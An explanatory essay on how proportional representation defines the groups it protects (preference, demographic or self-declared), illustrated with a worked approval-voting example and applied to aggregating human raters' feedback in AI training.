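# Which groups proportional representation should protect: groups defined by preferences, demographic categories or self-declared identity

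## What a group needs before it can claim its share

Proportional representation is a family of methods for choosing several winners at once so that each group's influence on the result matches its size. It is best known from parliamentary elections, where a party with 30 per cent of the votes gets roughly 30 per cent of the seats. Voters in these elections sort themselves into groups by choosing a party. Voting theorists, political philosophers, courts and, more recently, developers of AI systems have applied the idea in settings without parties, where someone must first decide which sets of people count as groups.

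A group is commonly defined as people who want the same outcomes (a preference group), people who share a category such as age, sex, race or region (a demographic group), or people who say they belong together (a self-declared group). These groups often contain different people, so a result that is proportional under one definition can shut out a fifth of the population under another.

### Committees, ballots and quotas

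The simplest setting for comparing the definitions comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. An election fills a fixed number of seats, k, and the k winning candidates form the committee. Its members need not be people. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, list film recommendations, search results and sites for public facilities among the things such an election can select. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, consider selecting comments or views to represent those of a large population.

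Each voter fills in an approval ballot by marking every option she accepts. All marks count the same, so the ballot does not show how strongly she feels, and a blank may mean dislike or indifference. The ballot also contains no information about who she is.

With n voters and k seats, the quota is n/k voters per seat. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, give the reasoning in two steps. If there are k winners to choose, then intuitively any n/k voters deserve one of them. So if n/k voters have at least one candidate in common, at least one of them should approve of at least one winner. The second step adds the condition that the voters agree on a candidate, whereas the first considers only their number, and much of the dispute about groups is over whether that condition belongs there. To claim more seats, a larger group must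 agree on more candidates. Theorists call a group ℓ-cohesive if it contains at least ℓ quotas of voters who all approve at least ℓ common candidates, and such a group can claim ℓ seats, in a sense that the formal axioms make precise in several ways.

The figure n/k is the Hare quota. Many elections with ranked ballots use the smaller Droop quota, which *Justified Representation* (Casey and Elkind, 2025) defines as n/(k+1), rounded down, plus one. A smaller quota lets smaller groups claim seats, which makes the guarantee harder to satisfy. With 100 voters and five seats, the Hare quota is 20 and the Droop quota is 17. In the example that follows, every group can claim the same number of seats under either quota.

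### One hundred people and five seats

Suppose 100 voters fill five seats. Of these voters, 30 are northern and old, 30 northern and young, 20 southern and old, and 20 southern and young. How they vote depends only partly on their region and age.

| People | Number | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Northern-old | 30 | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 |
| Southern-old | 20 | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 |
| Northern-young, first part | 10 | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 |
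| Northern-young, second part | 20 | b1, b2 |
| Southern-young | 5 each | d1 only, d2 only, d3 only or d4 only |

The first three rows form bloc A, whose 60 members make up three quotas. They agree on five candidates, so they can claim three seats. Bloc B, the other 20 northern-young, makes up one quota and agrees on two candidates, so it can claim one seat. No group has a claim on the fifth seat.

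If the organisers counted approvals, bloc A would win every seat, because each of its candidates has 60 and no other candidate has more than 20. Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, gives less weight to each additional committee member a voter approves. A voter adds 1 to a committee's score for the first member she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins.

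No two blocs here share a candidate, so we can add up the score one seat at a time. Bloc A's first seat adds 60, its second 30, its third 20, its fourth 15 and its fifth 12. Bloc B's first seat adds 20 and its second 10. Each d-candidate adds 5. The five largest of these numbers are 60, 30, 20, 20 and 15, so the committee is a1, a2, a3, a4 and b1, with a score of 145. Any four of the a-candidates would score the same, as would b2 in place of b1, but ties go to the lower-numbered candidate. Replacing a4 with b2 would lower the score to 140, and replacing a4 with d1 would lower it to 135.

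The free seat thus goes to bloc A, but that is a feature of PAV, and other well-known rules fill it differently.

| Rule | What the rule maximises | Committee | Southern-young who approve a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval count | Total approvals | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | 0 of 20 |
| PAV | Total score with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | a1, a2, a3, a4, b1 | 0 of 20 |
| Monroe | Voters matched to a winner they approve, with 20 voters to each winner | a1, a2, a3, b1, d1 | 5 of 20 |
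| Chamberlin–Courant | Voters with at least one winner they approve | a1, b1, d1, d2, d3 | 15 of 20 |

Lackner and Skowron report that, when voters fall into parties, PAV gives the same seats as the D'Hondt method, and Monroe's rule gives the same seats as the method of largest remainders, provided k divides n. The method of largest remainders first allocates seats for full quotas, then allocates any remaining seats to the largest leftover fractions. Blocs A and B use up their quotas exactly, so the only remainders belong to the southern-young, with a quarter of a quota for each group of five. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is not proportional. Chingoma and colleagues treat it as the standard measure of diverse representation, where a larger group should not get more winners for being larger, and they argue that this is often the better aim for summaries of public opinion. In the example, the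 rule reduces the 60 members of bloc A to one seat, the same number that the five supporters of d1 get.

The PAV committee is the base case here because proportionality is at issue. The southern-young make up a full quota but have no winner. Bloc B is the same size and has one, while the southern-old, also the same size, each approve four. Is this unjust to the southern-young?

Giving d1 the seat that went to a4 would have taken away nothing that any group could claim, and it would have helped people who had no winner instead of people who already had three. That counts in favour of the southern-young. But d1 has only five supporters, so 15 of the southern-young would still have nobody. Bloc A's four seats give it one winner for every 15 members, which is not generous compared with one winner for five. If the southern-young were wronged as a group, they had a claim to a seat even though they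 agree on no one to fill it. Denying that they were wronged means holding that the age and region these 20 people share make no difference to what they can claim. The ballots cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on what a group is.

### Raters instead of voters

AI developers face the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare pairs of answers from a language model already trained on a large collection of text. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how good any answer is, and the developer tunes the language model towards answers that score well. The raters disagree a good deal. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters quotes a survey that puts agreement, among raters or between raters and researchers, at 63 to 77 per cent in studies from 2020 to 2022. Yet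 the reward model must give each answer one score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual method does this by treating conflicting judgments as noisy readings of a single truth. Peters illustrates what can go wrong with a toy case in which 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If the majority prevails on each prompt separately, the combined judgment goes against emojis every time. A proportional method, which would keep track of the same raters across prompts, should favour emojis on about 40 per cent of them. The emoji lovers are an easy case because they all want the same thing. Before a developer can give young or southern raters their share of the training signal, it has to decide whether they count as groups.

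### Who lists the groups, who sorts people into them, and what they must show

Promising proportional influence to voters or raters involves three separate decisions: who lists the groups (if there is a list), who assigns people to them, and what a group must show before it is owed any influence. The definitions differ on all three.

| Definition | Who lists the groups | Who assigns people | What a group must show |
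|---|---|---|---|
| Preference group | Nobody; any set of voters may qualify | The voters, by how they vote | Enough members, and options that they all approve |
| Demographic group | A legislature, a statistical office or the system's designer | Whoever keeps the records | Enough members |
| Self-declared group | The organisers, or the members themselves | Each person for herself | Enough people who sign up |

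The main advantage of defining groups by preferences is that nobody has to list the protected groups in advance. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a city that wants to build three parks. A third of the residents live in a spread-out suburb and a third in each of two dense centres, which are close together. If the planner minimises total walking distance, the suburb gets two parks and the two centres share one. Under the paper's proportional rule, any third of the residents can object if another site is nearer to every one of them than the park they have now, so each centre gets its own park. If one centre is home mostly to a racial minority, the rule protects those residents even though the planner has no data on race and never thought of them as a group.

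Someone still draws up the list of options, however, and people can only agree on a site that is on the map or a candidate who is on the ballot. Some methods that start from preferences also reintroduce a list of groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts raters' feedback into clusters and fits a separate reward model to each, so that a common preference cannot outweigh a rare one. The boundaries between clusters were unclear because the groups differed more in style than in substance. The choice of clustering method may well determine which group feedback near a boundary falls into.

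Whether a demographic group can claim a share depends mostly on which categories are listed. Sorting the 100 people by age alone gives two groups of 50, with two and a half quotas each. Sorting them by region alone gives the north three quotas and the south two. The southern-young count as a group only if whoever draws up the list combines age with region. They then hold exactly one quota and can claim a seat without agreeing on anything. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies this demographic definition to AI training by selecting or weighting feedback until it matches demographic targets.

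In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ask which humans should give input, and part of that question is why a group's share of the raters should matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on what raters are for. If they only apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, the pool doesn't need to be representative. If they are there to spot harms that outsiders miss, the pool needs a wide range of people, and the proportions matter less. Proportions matter most directly if the raters act as a sort of small legislature for everyone else, since their authority then rests on being a representative sample. In the case of the southern-young, giving d1 a seat could be useful if its purpose is to bring in what young southerners know, but there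 is no obvious person to fill a seat meant to speak for all 20 of them.

Work on AI training does not always distinguish groups defined by preferences from groups defined by demographics. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on feedback that each group keeps on its own server, lets a group be "a distinct demographic or preference cluster", such as a country in one dataset and a demographic category in another. The choice would make little difference for the southern-old, who all vote alike. The southern-young are one group of 20 if defined by demographics, but four groups of five if defined by preferences.

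Under self-declaration, people choose their own group instead of being sorted by officials or algorithms. Writers on power-sharing in divided societies similarly distinguish constitutions that fix the communities in advance, as Cyprus's did in 1960, from arrangements that let groups form and define themselves. The drawback is that a group's size becomes the number of people who sign up, which may be well below the number who could. We don't yet know what the southern-young would sign up as. All 20 enrolling under one name would hold a quota, but if eight preferred to enrol simply as young, the other twelve would fall short of one.

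## Groups defined by shared approvals

In most work in social choice theory, the southern-young would have no claim to a seat. A set of voters counts as a group only if it is ℓ-cohesive, meaning that it has at least ℓ quotas of members who all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates. The southern-young are numerous enough for ℓ = 1, but there is no candidate they all approve.

Bloc A is 3-cohesive and bloc B is 1-cohesive. Any 20 members of bloc A also form a 1-cohesive group, and any 40 form a 2-cohesive group. Nobody outside the two blocs belongs to a cohesive group.

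### What a cohesive group can claim

Theorists state the claims of cohesive groups as axioms, which a committee either satisfies or fails. Justified representation (JR), which Aziz and colleagues introduced, covers the case ℓ = 1. It requires that in every 1-cohesive group, at least one member approves at least one winner. Their extended justified representation (EJR) requires that in every ℓ-cohesive group, at least one member approves at least ℓ winners. *Proportional Justified Representation*, by Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), introduced a condition between the two. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that for every ℓ-cohesive group, at least ℓ winners are each approved by someone in the group, though not necessarily by the same person.

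| Committee | Rule that chose it | JR | PJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | Approval count | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| a1, a2, a3, a4, b1 | PAV | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| a1, a2, a3, b1, d1 | Monroe | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| a1, b1, d1, d2, d3 | Chamberlin–Courant | Satisfies | Fails | Fails |

The approval count fails because bloc B has a full quota but no winner. The Chamberlin–Courant committee passes JR but gives bloc A only one winner for its three quotas. The other two committees satisfy every axiom, although they fill the fifth seat differently.

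PJR and EJR give the same results in this table only because the members of each bloc vote identically. Suppose instead that bloc A lives in three neighbourhoods of 20 voters, and each neighbourhood also approves its own local candidate, e1, e2 or e3. The committee e1, e2, e3, b1, d1 satisfies PJR because bloc A's members together approve three of the winners. It fails EJR because each member approves only one winner, even though all 60 approve the same five other candidates.

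Whether that is a fault depends on what the committee is for. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues defend PJR with the idea of perfect representation, in which the voters divide into k equal sets, each with its own winner whom all its members approve. In their example eight voters fill four seats, so two voters make a quota. Voters 1 to 4 approve only c1, c2, c3 and c4 respectively. Voters 5 to 8 also approve c1 to c4 respectively, and all four of them approve c5 and c6 as well. Electing c1 to c4 achieves perfect representation, because each winner has two supporters and every voter approves one winner. But voters 5 to 8 are a 2-cohesive group in which each member has only one winner, so this committee fails EJR. Any committee that satisfies EJR must drop one of the four, which leaves the voter who approves only that candidate without a winner.

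EJR therefore favours people who agree on many candidates, sometimes at the expense of people who approve of only one. PJR seems the better standard for a parliament, where it matters that each voter has a representative. But Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show that EJR gives much stronger guarantees of average satisfaction.

Even EJR promises ℓ winners to only one member of the group. Aziz and colleagues report that on some ballots no committee can give every member that many. Suppose six voters are filling two seats, so that three voters make a quota. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve one candidate, voters 3, 4 and 5 a second, and voters 5, 6 and 1 a third. Any two of these candidates satisfy only five voters, and the voter left over belongs to a cohesive group.

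The guarantee extends well beyond one person because it also applies to every subset of the group. If we set aside a member of bloc A who approves three winners, the remaining 59 still contain two quotas, so one of them must approve at least two winners. We can then set that person aside and repeat the argument, which shows that at least 21 of the 60 approve two or more winners and at least 41 approve one or more.

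### Finding the groups without a list

One hundred voters contain more than 500 quintillion sets of 20, and JR protects every set whose members all approve the same candidate. Checking a committee only requires counting, for each candidate, the supporters who approve none of the winners. The committee fails JR if any candidate has at least n/k such supporters, and passes otherwise. In the example this takes 11 counts, one for each candidate on the ballot.

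Finding a committee that passes is no harder. Aziz and colleagues use a greedy procedure:

1. Among voters who do not yet have a winner, find the largest group with a common approved candidate.
2. Elect that candidate and set aside everyone who approves her.
3. Repeat until the seats run out or every voter has a winner, and fill any spare seats at will.

The procedure never needs more than k seats to satisfy JR. While a cohesive group has no winner, its common candidate has at least n/k waiting supporters. The procedure always picks the candidate with the most waiting supporters, so it sets aside at least n/k voters at that step. If a group were still waiting after k steps, the procedure would already have set aside at least k × n/k = n voters, leaving no one to form the group.

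On the 100 voters, the procedure elects a1 and sets aside 60 people, then elects b1 and sets aside another 20. JR now holds, with three seats still unfilled. If the procedure continues, it elects d1, d2 and d3, each representing five more voters, which produces the Chamberlin–Courant committee.

This treatment of large groups can look absurd. Aziz and colleagues give a case with three seats in which 98 voters approve a and b, one voter approves c and one approves d. The greedy procedure elects c, d and only one of a and b. Their remedy is to set aside only one quota of supporters for each winner, so that the rest of a large group can help elect someone else. In the earlier example with 100 voters, this version elects a1, a2, a3, b1 and d1, as Monroe's rule did. Neither procedure guarantees EJR. Of the rules that Aziz and colleagues examined, only PAV does, and no other weights in place of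 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would work.

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Dummett described an older counterpart for ranked ballots, the solid coalition. Its voters all rank the same set of candidates above all others, in any order. A coalition with ℓ quotas of voters is entitled to ℓ seats for candidates in its set, if the set is large enough. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt this condition to condensing many raters' rankings into a few, and prove that a small collection of rankings meeting it always exists.

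### Constituencies that voters form themselves

The political case for letting ballots define groups starts from the risk that whoever draws up an official list will leave a group out, through ignorance or malice. The axioms cover any group that is large enough and votes alike, whether its members are cyclists or a religious minority.

Group membership can also change from one vote to the next. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) extends the axioms to a series of decisions. Under its version of PJR, if a group with 30 per cent of the voters agrees on half the decisions, the outcomes of at least 15 per cent of all decisions must each have the approval of at least one group member. A northern pensioner can therefore be grouped with other pensioners in votes on pensions and with other northerners in votes on railways, without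 registering as either.

The idea is much older than the axioms. In *A Treatise on the Election of Representatives* (1859), the English barrister Thomas Hare, after whom the Hare quota is named, proposed letting voters anywhere in the country combine their votes to elect a candidate. Each voter would list names in order of preference. Once a candidate reached the quota, further ballots for him would pass to the next name on each list.

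John Stuart Mill endorsed Hare's plan in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that in geographical constituencies, voters on the losing side are represented by someone they voted against. Under the plan, every member of parliament would have a unanimous constituency, and any minority large enough to fill a quota would get a member even if its supporters were spread across the country. Mill was thinking especially of educated voters, who were outnumbered in every town but could pool their votes without an official drawing a district for them.

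In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot thought that such "voluntary constituencies" would hand power to whoever organised them. Somebody has to persuade scattered voters to back the same candidate, and party managers are well placed to do it. He also expected the members they elected to be more partisan, since voters who had gathered around a cause would tolerate little independence. His objection applies to the southern-young, who could already fill a quota if someone organised them behind d1.

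The American legal scholar Lani Guinier reached a similar position from the opposite starting point, the exclusion of black voters. The usual remedy in American voting law was to draw districts where a racial minority formed the majority. In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), Guinier objected that this practice lets whoever draws the map decide which of a voter's identities matters, and treats where people live as a stand-in for what they want. Black voters outside the district gain little from it, and other residents inside it serve mainly to make up the required population.

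Guinier preferred cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may put several or all of them on one candidate. A minority that cares intensely about a candidate can concentrate its votes without anyone drawing a district around it. Guinier did not want race to drop out of politics, and she expected black voters to use the system as a group wherever they shared political aims. But women, environmentalists or poor voters of all races could use it in the same way.

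Under cumulative voting, each voter in the 100-person example would have five votes. If the southern-young put all of theirs on d1, she would receive 100, and bloc A could not keep her out because its 300 votes would give five candidates only 60 each, or four candidates 75 each. If the southern-young stayed divided, their four candidates would receive 25 votes each and lose. A minority therefore does not have to persuade a mapmaker, but its members still have to agree on whom to support.

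### Interests that no ballot records

The main weakness of defining groups by ballots is that people can share a serious interest without voting alike. Suppose the southern-young all rent homes on a flood plain, but none of the 11 candidates has mentioned flooding. If they vote on other issues and their votes scatter, it would be wrong to infer that they have nothing in common.

Adding a candidate can solve part of the problem. Suppose a new candidate, f, campaigns on flood defences and all 20 southern-young approve her alongside their existing choices. They are now a 1-cohesive group, and PAV elects f in place of a4 because she adds 20 to the score and a4 adds only 15. So when people know what threatens them and can nominate candidates, the definition can serve them well. JR alone would guarantee them less, since a committee containing d1 but not f satisfies it.

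People may also share a risk without knowing it when they vote, for instance if employers' software quietly rejects applicants from their postcode. Or they may agree on what they want to prevent but not on what they want. As Lackner and Skowron point out, approval ballots do not distinguish opposition from indifference, so if 20 people all oppose the same candidate, their shared opposition gives them no claim to representation.

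The formal guarantees also count all decisions equally, however important they are. Suppose a group with 20 per cent of the voters agrees on only ten of 100 decisions, all ten about flooding. Chandak and colleagues' version of PJR guarantees only that two of the 100 outcomes will each have the approval of someone in the group, not necessarily the same person both times. Neither outcome has to concern flooding. Chandak and colleagues suggest letting voters weight issues by importance, since some issues may matter more to certain minorities, but they leave this to future work.

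The flood case shows that scattered votes are weak evidence against a shared interest, especially when the voters did not help choose the options. It does not show that age and region identify the right groups. A list of categories could miss people on the flood plain just as easily, if it included old southerners on high ground and left out young northerners by the river.

### Keeping each rater's answers together

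The emoji lovers in the example from Peters can get their way on 40 per cent of prompts only if the developer links each rater's answers across prompts. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén devised one rule that uses this link for elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of load, which its supporters share. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any supporter as low as possible. With 60 raters against emojis and 40 in favour, a decision against emojis adds 1/60 to each opponent's load, and a decision for them adds 1/40 to each supporter's.

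The opponents of emojis win the first prompt because a win would bring their charge to 1/60 each, compared with 1/40 for the supporters. A second win would bring the opponents' charge to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so the supporters win the second prompt. The opponents win the third. The fourth is a tie at 1/20, and whichever group loses it wins the fifth. After five prompts the supporters have won two, or 40 per cent, and the pattern then repeats.

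Turning this toy case into a working system raises several problems. Peters notes that developers would need datasets that identify each rater, and that one person can judge only a small number of prompts. Ratings also mix taste with fact. If 40 per cent of raters believe a false date, nobody wants the model to give that date on 40 per cent of prompts. The proportional pattern might also disappear again when the developer fits a single reward model to the combined judgments.

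Peters offers preliminary evidence from an experiment he ran with Chandak and Goel. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The site had collected only 13 comparisons from each respondent, too few to model individuals accurately, so they trained one preference model for each of 197 countries. They then held 100 rounds of voting, with 100 options in each, and every country approved the option that its model ranked first. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 samples from each country.

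The combined model, trained on data that gave every country equal weight, made the same choice as simple approval voting in 84 per cent of rounds, so it behaved much like a plurality vote rather than a proportional blend. Five rules designed for proportionality spread satisfaction more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off.

The result is suggestive, but the "voters" were countries. Chandak and colleagues had sorted people by a demographic category before any preference group could form, so a minority inside a country had no vote of its own, and a small country counted as much as a large one. They also chose options on which the countries disagreed, because the countries' preferences over random options were very similar.

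In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on disagreement in three datasets, including the Moral Machine. They represent each type of voter by a list of weights on the features of an option, and ask how to combine the lists into one. Averaging them can leave a minority with no influence. If 60 per cent hold weights v and 40 per cent hold the exact opposite, the average is 0.6v − 0.4v = 0.2v, which ranks everything as the majority does. Their alternative averages the directions of the weights. In this example, it produces weights at an angle of 72 degrees to the majority's and 108 degrees to the minority's. When the options are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 60 per cent of pairs of options and with the minority on 40 per cent.

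On the original data, however, all the methods gave voters at least their proportional share of agreement, because people's weights were so similar. The methods' results differed only after Baharav and colleagues selected subsets with more disagreement. Proportional methods therefore matter most on contested questions, and a developer who tests them on ordinary prompts may see no difference.

Preference groups can also form when a user asks a question. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers contentious questions by consulting simulations of individual people. The system might hold 1,000 simulated people but have time to consult only ten for each prompt, so the quota for one place is 100 people. Each person starts with one unit of money. The method gradually lowers the standard for an acceptable answer,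 and whenever the people who accept an answer together hold 100 units, they buy it one of the ten places.

The resulting guarantee is related to PJR. If ℓ quotas of people all value some unselected answer at a given level or higher, then at least ℓ selected answers must each be valued at that level or higher by someone among them. The groups are formed separately for each prompt, whereas an earlier system consulted a fixed set of community models. In tests on political questions and personal-advice posts, the method met the condition more often than random selection or a standard clustering method. However, the tests measured representation of simulated people, so how well the method represents the real people depends on how good the simulations are.

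### Estimating group sizes from anonymous comparisons

Many datasets do not record who made which comparison. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to respect group sizes without this information. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires a model to give each answer with a probability of at least α times the share of people whose favourite it is. An α of 1 means exact proportionality, and an α near 0 means that some group gets almost nothing.

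Anonymous comparisons put an upper limit on the share of people who favour each answer, though they do not reveal the exact share. People whose favourite is x will prefer x in every comparison, so if x wins only 30 per cent of the time against some rival, at most 30 per cent of people can have x as their favourite. Kim and colleagues use each answer's lowest win rate against any rival as an upper bound on its group's size, and then set the model's probabilities in proportion to these bounds.

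Suppose 50 per cent of people rank three answers in the order x, y, z; 30 per cent rank them y, z, x; and 20 per cent rank them z, y, x.

| Answer | Share who rank it first | Worst result against a rival | Probability under the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| y | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| z | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The method overstates support for y, which is many people's second choice. But a different population, in which 40 per cent favour x, 40 per cent y and 20 per cent z, could produce exactly the same comparisons, and the method's probabilities are close to those shares. No procedure that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two populations. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no such procedure can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

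Their method does better than that on real preferences. They drew 100,000 anonymous comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF put all its weight on one film, which people preferred to a randomly chosen film 78 per cent of the time, and its α was zero. The proportional method reached an α of 0.49, but the preference rate fell to 60 per cent. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since no method can satisfy the axiom and also always choose an answer that beats every other by majority. A setting in the method lets the developer balance the two aims. Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

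The evidence from language models is more limited. Kim and colleagues tuned a small model on two sets of comparisons made by GPT-4.1 and compared the result with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the answers differed in style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in the expertise they assumed. GPT-4.1 also sorted the outputs into groups, so these figures provide little evidence about how human raters would fare.

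The method treats scattered people differently from how a committee election does. Five people who share a favourite cannot win a quarter of a seat, but a model that answers many times can give their favourite answer 5 per cent of the time. If each southern-young person's favourite is the one d-candidate she approves, exact proportionality would give the four candidates 20 per cent between them, without any agreement among their supporters. At the α of 0.49 from the film data, however, each would be guaranteed less than 2.5 per cent.

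## People whose views form no bloc

Committee seats cannot be divided, so an election rule must set how much agreement a group needs to win one. Under EJR, a group that wants ℓ seats must agree on the same ℓ candidates, which people with overlapping tastes often cannot do. Other people hold a diffuse viewpoint. They may be numerous, but they approve too few of the same candidates to be cohesive at all. Theorists have proposed conditions that require less agreement or apply to smaller groups. These help voters whose ballots overlap but do little for people like the southern-young, whose 20 votes are split evenly among four candidates.

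### Voters who agree in part

Suppose 100 voters again fill five seats, this time with the following ballots.

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 20 | x, y, p1 |
| 20 | y, z, p2 |
| 20 | x, z, p3 |
| 40 | c1, c2, c3, c4 |

The first 60 voters make up three quotas, but no candidate is approved by all of them, and any two of their blocks share only one candidate. Under the committee p1, p2, p3, c1, c2, each of the 60 approves one winner and each of the 40 approves two. This committee satisfies EJR, because two blocks of 20 could claim a second winner only if they agreed on two candidates.

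The committee satisfies EJR, but electing x, y and z in place of p1, p2 and p3 would give each of the 60 two winners and leave the other 40 no worse off. The original committee fails three stronger conditions.

| Condition | What a group needs | What it can then demand | Can some committee always meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EJR | ℓ quotas of voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates | A member who approves at least ℓ winners | Yes |
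| Full justified representation (FJR) | One quota of voters for each candidate in some set, with every member approving at least ℓ of the set | A member who approves at least ℓ winners | Yes |
| EJR+ | ℓ quotas of voters who all approve one unelected candidate | A member who approves at least ℓ winners | Yes |
| The core | One quota of voters for each candidate in some set, with every member approving more of the set than of the committee | A different committee | Unknown |

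FJR protects weakly cohesive groups. A group is weakly cohesive if there is a set of candidates for which it has at least one quota of members per candidate, and every member approves at least ℓ candidates in the set, though perhaps not the same ones. The 60 voters make up at least three quotas, enough for x, y and z, and each approves two of the three. FJR therefore requires that at least one of the 60 approve at least two winners, but none does when p1, p2, p3, c1 and c2 are elected.

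EJR+ applies to one unelected candidate at a time. Candidate x has 40 supporters, which is two quotas, so at least one of them should approve at least two winners. The core is a concept from game theory in which the committee is a proposal that groups may reject. Here the 60 voters can reject it by proposing x, y and z, which they all prefer. A committee in the core always satisfies FJR, because if every member of a weakly cohesive group approved fewer than ℓ winners, they would all prefer the set of candidates that the group's size entitles it to. FJR and EJR+ overlap, but neither implies the other.

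Some of these conditions are easier for organisers to use than others. To check EJR+, one takes each unelected candidate and each ℓ, and counts the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners. The committee fails if any count reaches ℓ quotas. EJR has no such shortcut and is hard to verify in large elections. Casey and Elkind report that PAV satisfies EJR+, and on these ballots it elects x, y, z and two of the c-candidates. They also note that FJR is the exception among conditions of this kind, because nobody has found a fast rule that always satisfies it. Dong and Peters (2026) report in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* that nobody knows whether every election has a committee in the core.

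### Why the southern-young still have no claim

In the main example, PAV elects a1, a2, a3, a4 and b1, and none of the southern-young voters approves any of them. They still cannot object under the core, the most demanding of these conditions on what a group may propose, because their 20 votes entitle them to propose only one candidate, and only five of them approve each d-candidate.

Joining with others does not help. Members of bloc A already have four winners and would gain only from a set containing all five a-candidates, which requires the votes of all 100 people. Members of bloc B would gain only from a set containing both b1 and b2, which needs 40 votes, and the bloc has 20. Adding d-candidates to either set increases the number of votes needed by 20 per candidate and brings in at most five more supporters. The PAV committee is therefore in the core.

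The same obstacle arises in any election. To replace the committee with a set of t candidates, a group needs t quotas of members who each approve at least one candidate in the set. Together the t candidates then receive at least t quotas of approvals, so at least one of them must have a full quota of supporters in the group. For FJR, by the same count, some candidate must have at least ℓ quotas of supporters. In the case with x, y and z, the 60 voters give the three candidates 120 approvals, or 40 each.

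Weak cohesion therefore lets voters pool different approvals, but only around candidates who are already popular. If no candidate has a quota of supporters within a group, the group has no claim of its own under any condition in the table, however large it is. In an example from *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025), twelve voters fill three seats, so the quota is four. No candidate has four supporters among the last eight voters, so a committee that represents only the first four is in the core.

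### Whether a complaint must name a candidate

One defence of these results is that an election can only remedy a complaint by electing someone. Dong and Peters develop this into a general account of proportionality. They argue that if a committee is unfair, it should be unfair to an identifiable group. In an election between parties, that group can point to unelected candidates from its own party. In an election without parties, they argue, a group with a complaint should be able to name unelected candidates whom all its members support. Otherwise, its members may each be dissatisfied for different reasons.

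If one accepts this, EJR+ has a strong claim to be the right standard. Dong and Peters prove that it is the strictest condition in which every complaint names such a candidate and which also meets two further requirements. First, the condition must allow exactly those party-list results in which each party gets at least its share of the seats, rounded down, or all its candidates if it has fewer. Second, a complaint must still hold if every member of the group switches to the ballot of any one member.

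They also argue against stopping at EJR. Suppose four voters fill six seats, so two voters can claim up to three. Voter 1 approves c1, c2 and c3, voter 2 approves c1 and c2, and the committee includes c1 and c3 but not c2. The committee satisfies EJR, since the two voters agree on two candidates and voter 1 has two winners. If voter 2 also comes to approve c3, the pair agree on three candidates and can claim three winners, so the committee fails EJR even though the only change is that voter 2 likes the result better. EJR+ rejects the committee from the start, because both voters already approve c2 and neither has three winners.

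However, requiring a shared candidate can leave a large group with few winners. Suppose 60 voters all approve g, half of them also approve h1, and the other half also approve h2. The remaining 40 all approve c1 to c4. The committee g, c1, c2, c3, c4 gives the 60 voters one winner and the other 40 four. It satisfies EJR+, because the only candidate on whom all 60 agree has already won, and h1 and h2 have 30 supporters each, ten short of the two quotas needed to claim a second winner. It violates FJR, because the 60 voters make up three quotas, enough to claim g, h1 and h2, and each voter approves two of those three. Dong and Peters give a similar example and accept that EJR+ can permit results that seem unfair. They also acknowledge that their account leaves out FJR and the core.

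They suggest going further with a condition called the sub-core, in which a complaint may name several candidates and each member need only approve one of them. The group must be larger for each name it adds. A group with no winners would need four quotas, or 80 people, to complain with d1, d2, d3 and d4 on its list, so the sub-core brings the southern-young no closer to a claim.

A more basic objection is that agreement depends on who stood for election. All 20 southern-young approved candidate f, who campaigned on flood defences. If f is on the ballot and loses, the committee a1, a2, a3, a4, b1 fails EJR+. If f never stands, the same committee passes, although the southern-young still live on the flood plain. Dong and Peters build this feature into their account through one of their axioms, independence of losers, which requires an acceptable committee to stay acceptable when an unelected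 candidate drops out. Someone who can keep f off the ballot can therefore remove the group's grounds for complaint.

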